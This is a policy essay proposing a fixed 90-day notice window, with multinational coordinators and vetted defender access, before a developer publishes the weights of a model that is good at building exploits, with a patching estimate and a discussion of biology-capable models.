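Outsiders know little about how the rest works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the government had finished the testing framework in August but had not published it. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, or whether a participating developer could share a model with foreign governments.

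### A procedure for an open-weight model that can hack

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that is good at building exploits. Combining parts of these proposals with what vulnerability finders already do gives a workable procedure.

The developer would test the model during training with its safeguards switched off, because somebody will remove them once the weights are public. It would have to give notice if the model clearly outperformed every model people can already download, for example by ten percentage points on an agreed test of exploit-building. GLM-5.3 would probably have met this threshold, since it scored 30 points above its predecessor on ExploitBench. The test questions can stay secret so that nobody trains on them. Unlike the American threshold, this one should be public so that developers in any country can apply it.

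The developer tells coordinators in several countries at the same time, within 72 hours. If it told only its own government, an intelligence agency could use the vulnerabilities before anyone fixed them. The developer also reports any vulnerabilities the model has already found to the maintainers of the affected software, under the ordinary rules of coordinated disclosure.

The window opens when approved defenders can start using the model on the developer's servers, without receiving the weights. OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, is a reasonable guide to what they need. OpenAI lets them use a model that refuses fewer requests, so they can look for vulnerabilities, analyse malicious software and check patches, but it still blocks password theft and attacks on other people's systems. Anyone using the most permissive models must also have a login that resists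 phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their passwords. Maintainers who are too busy to run the model themselves would get confirmed findings and draft patches from the coordinator.

Within a week of opening the window, the developer announces when it will close, much as Project Zero does when it reports a vulnerability. Each month the developer publishes how many vulnerabilities it has reported and how many have a patch. The coordinator publishes the list of organisations with access.

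On day 90 the developer may publish the weights but does not have to. It releases its test results and the details of the patched vulnerabilities. The coordinator tells users how to protect themselves against the worst of the unpatched ones, because anyone who downloads the model can now use it to look for them.

### Why the date should be fixed

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, uses the term "defender's window" for the time before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. Nobody has promised defenders that time, so they cannot know when it will end. A notice rule would guarantee them some of that time, at least from one developer.

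Defenders need to know the release date to decide what to repair first and when to have staff ready. A developer that agreed to wait "until defenders are prepared" could easily decide they were prepared when a competitor released something. Even a stated period can be cut short, as when Z.ai promised two weeks and published after eleven days.

The date protects the developer from waiting indefinitely for slow maintainers. Organisations with early access might not mind such a delay, because they lose an advantage when everyone else gets the model, and an intelligence agency might not mind either.

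The developer can always choose to wait longer, but only the coordinator should be able to require an extension. It should be able to do so once, for at most 30 days, and only for specific severe vulnerabilities whose maintainers have set a patch date. Project Zero no longer has time to negotiate such extensions, but hazardous models are rare enough for someone to consider each request properly. Silvanovich kept exceptions for vulnerabilities that are already public or under attack. By the same reasoning, the notice period should end early if someone steals the weights and posts them.

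### What 90 days would achieve

Imagine that the model has found 2,400 unfixed vulnerabilities, about as many as Z.ai had under embargo when it announced GLM-5.3. If maintainers fix half of those remaining every 45 days, the number left after *t* days is:

2,400 × 2^(−*t*/45)

The table also uses the nine weeks that Landolt and colleagues allowed for installing a patch. As a simplification, it counts every patch as uninstalled until the nine weeks end and as installed afterwards.

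| Day | No patch | Patched, not yet installed | Patched and installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,930 | 470 | 0 |
| 30 | 1,510 | 890 | 0 |
| 90 | 600 | 980 | 820 |
| 120 | 380 | 620 | 1,400 |
| 210 | 90 | 160 | 2,150 |

After 14 days maintainers have fixed only a fifth of the vulnerabilities, and even after 30 days users have had little time to install patches. By day 90 three-quarters of the vulnerabilities have a patch, and about a third are fixed on users' machines. The people who download the model will also find vulnerabilities that nobody found during the window, so the table somewhat understates how many remain.

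The last two rows roughly match the four and seven months that AISI found open-weight models took to catch up with hosted ones. Waiting that long would protect more people, but by then a rival would probably have published something similar. A 90-day window would end at least a month earlier. But one open-weight developer can follow another much sooner. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July 2026, less than a month before Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3.

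Landolt and colleagues give some support for having a window. When they varied their model's inputs, giving defenders a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases for every generation of AI they examined. This finding is more robust than any specific estimate of how many days the window should last.

The result depends heavily on how quickly maintainers work. If fixing half the remaining vulnerabilities took 180 days instead of 45, about 1,700 would still have no patch on day 90. Anthropic's experience with open-source projects suggests the slower rate is quite possible. In the formula, doubling the speed of repair reduces the number of unpatched vulnerabilities as much as doubling the window. Paying people to write and review patches may therefore be a better use of money than a longer delay, which would also give rivals more time to catch up.

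The order of repairs matters too. Z.ai's list included about 1,100 vulnerabilities of medium or high severity. If maintainers fixed these first, they would finish them around day 40 at the faster rate. Nobody can make hundreds of independent projects follow that order exactly, but a coordinator can tell each one which of its reports is most urgent.

An exclusive period for the government would leave maintainers less time to write patches. If only officials had access to the model for the first 30 of the 90 days and they shared no findings, about 950 vulnerabilities would remain unpatched after the 90 days, instead of 600. The American order lets officials share findings through the clearinghouse during that period, so the loss could be smaller. But ordinary maintainers would still have had less than the full 90 days in the May draft to patch vulnerabilities.

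### Who gets in first

For now, developers mostly choose their own early users. Many organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview by the time the company released Fable 5 in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the companies both limit misuse and make money from their models.

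Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was giving only a handful of partners its Astra model's full hacking abilities, and that it regarded sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. In November, OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers at first (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). A developer in this position may sincerely want to protect the most important systems, but the organizations that run them may also be its best customers.

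Developers also disagree about how widely to share access. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, Gold contrasted OpenAI, which was widening access for businesses and governments, with Anthropic, which thought tight control would do more for security. If one company accepts a hospital and the other rejects it, the hospital has nobody to appeal to. Garg and colleagues add that an excluded organisation cannot tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or a lack of connections, and that a competitor with access may use that access to win customers.

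Giving the choice to a government creates other problems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria behind the American threshold. The European Union's AI Office can also demand information and evaluate models, but its powers are set out in a published law. At the end of August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

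If early access depended on one government, foreign maintainers in particular could lose it overnight, in the middle of a repair. The export control directive of 12 June required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to RUSI, the company suspended access for everyone because it could not easily comply any other way. Americans would suffer too, since they use software maintained all over the world.

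Published criteria, a written reason for each refusal and an appeal to the coordinator would help with most of these complaints, but would not by themselves give small organisations early access. The American order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that should get better tools, but many of them buy their software and could not repair it themselves. They would gain more if their suppliers had early access and someone helped them install the patches.

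### Leaks and false alarms

Every organisation given access during the notice window could leak something. A leaked vulnerability endangers the users of one program, but a stolen login is worse because an attacker can use the model until the developer notices. Stolen weights would end the window, so defenders should use the model on the developer's servers. Even then, spies and criminals will know which company to attack once the window is announced, so the developer has to tighten its security before the announcement.

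False alarms are likely because hazardous models are rare. Suppose developers test 30 models in a year, three of which are hazardous, and the test flags 90% of the hazardous models and 10% of the others. On average, it would flag 2.7 hazardous models and 2.7 harmless ones, so half of all notices would delay a harmless model. An independent tester should therefore repeat the test within two weeks and be able to cancel the window.

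A model that passes its evaluations may still be dangerous. Evaluations may be better at revealing danger than at showing that a model is safe, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Vague definitions make both needless reports and missed dangers more likely. O'Brien and colleagues expected some companies to report everything because they feared liability, and others to report too little if they doubted that the law would protect them.

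### Rivals and modified copies

A voluntary rule cannot stop a rival from publishing a similar model. If one did so on day 40 of the example, about 1,300 vulnerabilities would still have no patch. Users would still be safer because of the 1,100 that maintainers had fixed by then. The coordinator would have much less reason to hold the cautious developer to day 90, but should first confirm that the rival's model is comparable.

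Coordinators could refuse to share confidential findings with a developer that ignored the rule, just as security companies exclude those who break embargoes. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that companies renting out computing power could help enforce the rule. These companies might decline to host a model whose developer gave no notice, though this would not affect people who ran it on their own machines.

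Modified copies are harder to deal with. O'Brien and colleagues expected some older models to gain dangerous abilities when people trained them further or connected them to better tools. The test before release should therefore include an attempt to produce such abilities by the same methods, perhaps by a skilled outside team with a few weeks and a modest budget. That team will miss some of the modifications that thousands of people try over the following years. If a modified copy crosses the threshold later, its maker may never have heard of the rule, and the coordinator can only warn defenders afterwards.

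### Hazards with no fix

The calculation above does not carry over to a biology model, because nobody would be removing the danger during the wait.

Notice has some value even then. O'Brien and colleagues imagine an improved, freely available tool for designing biological molecules that would really help someone design a pathogen. Early reports would let governments follow progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures. Companies that make DNA to order could screen suspicious orders more carefully. But this work can take years and might never make release safe, so it would be a mistake to promise a release date.

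The developer would have to replace the window with a lasting limit on access, keeping the weights private and giving access only to vetted biologists. Without an end date, the developer's choice of users matters more, because the people it turns away cannot get access by waiting three months. An outside body should hear appeals and check every year whether the restriction is still justified.

A developer that still wanted to publish weights could remove dangerous biological material from the training data. This might work better than it did for hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, because a model can be useful for most purposes without detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more infectious. The developer would need to check that an outside team could not restore that knowledge with a little more training. The model would also be less useful to people working on vaccines.

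If one defector could cause a catastrophe, neither measure is enough while it is voluntary, and only a law could require every developer to comply. The June directive showed that the American government can stop a hosted model within days. But it worked because Anthropic could cut off its users, and a similar order would achieve little after people had downloaded the weights. A law on open weights would have to apply before publication, for example by requiring a licence for models above a certain level of biological ability. Such a law would probably face a free speech challenge in the United States. It also wouldn't bind developers abroad, so other countries with leading open-weight developers, above all China, would need similar rules.
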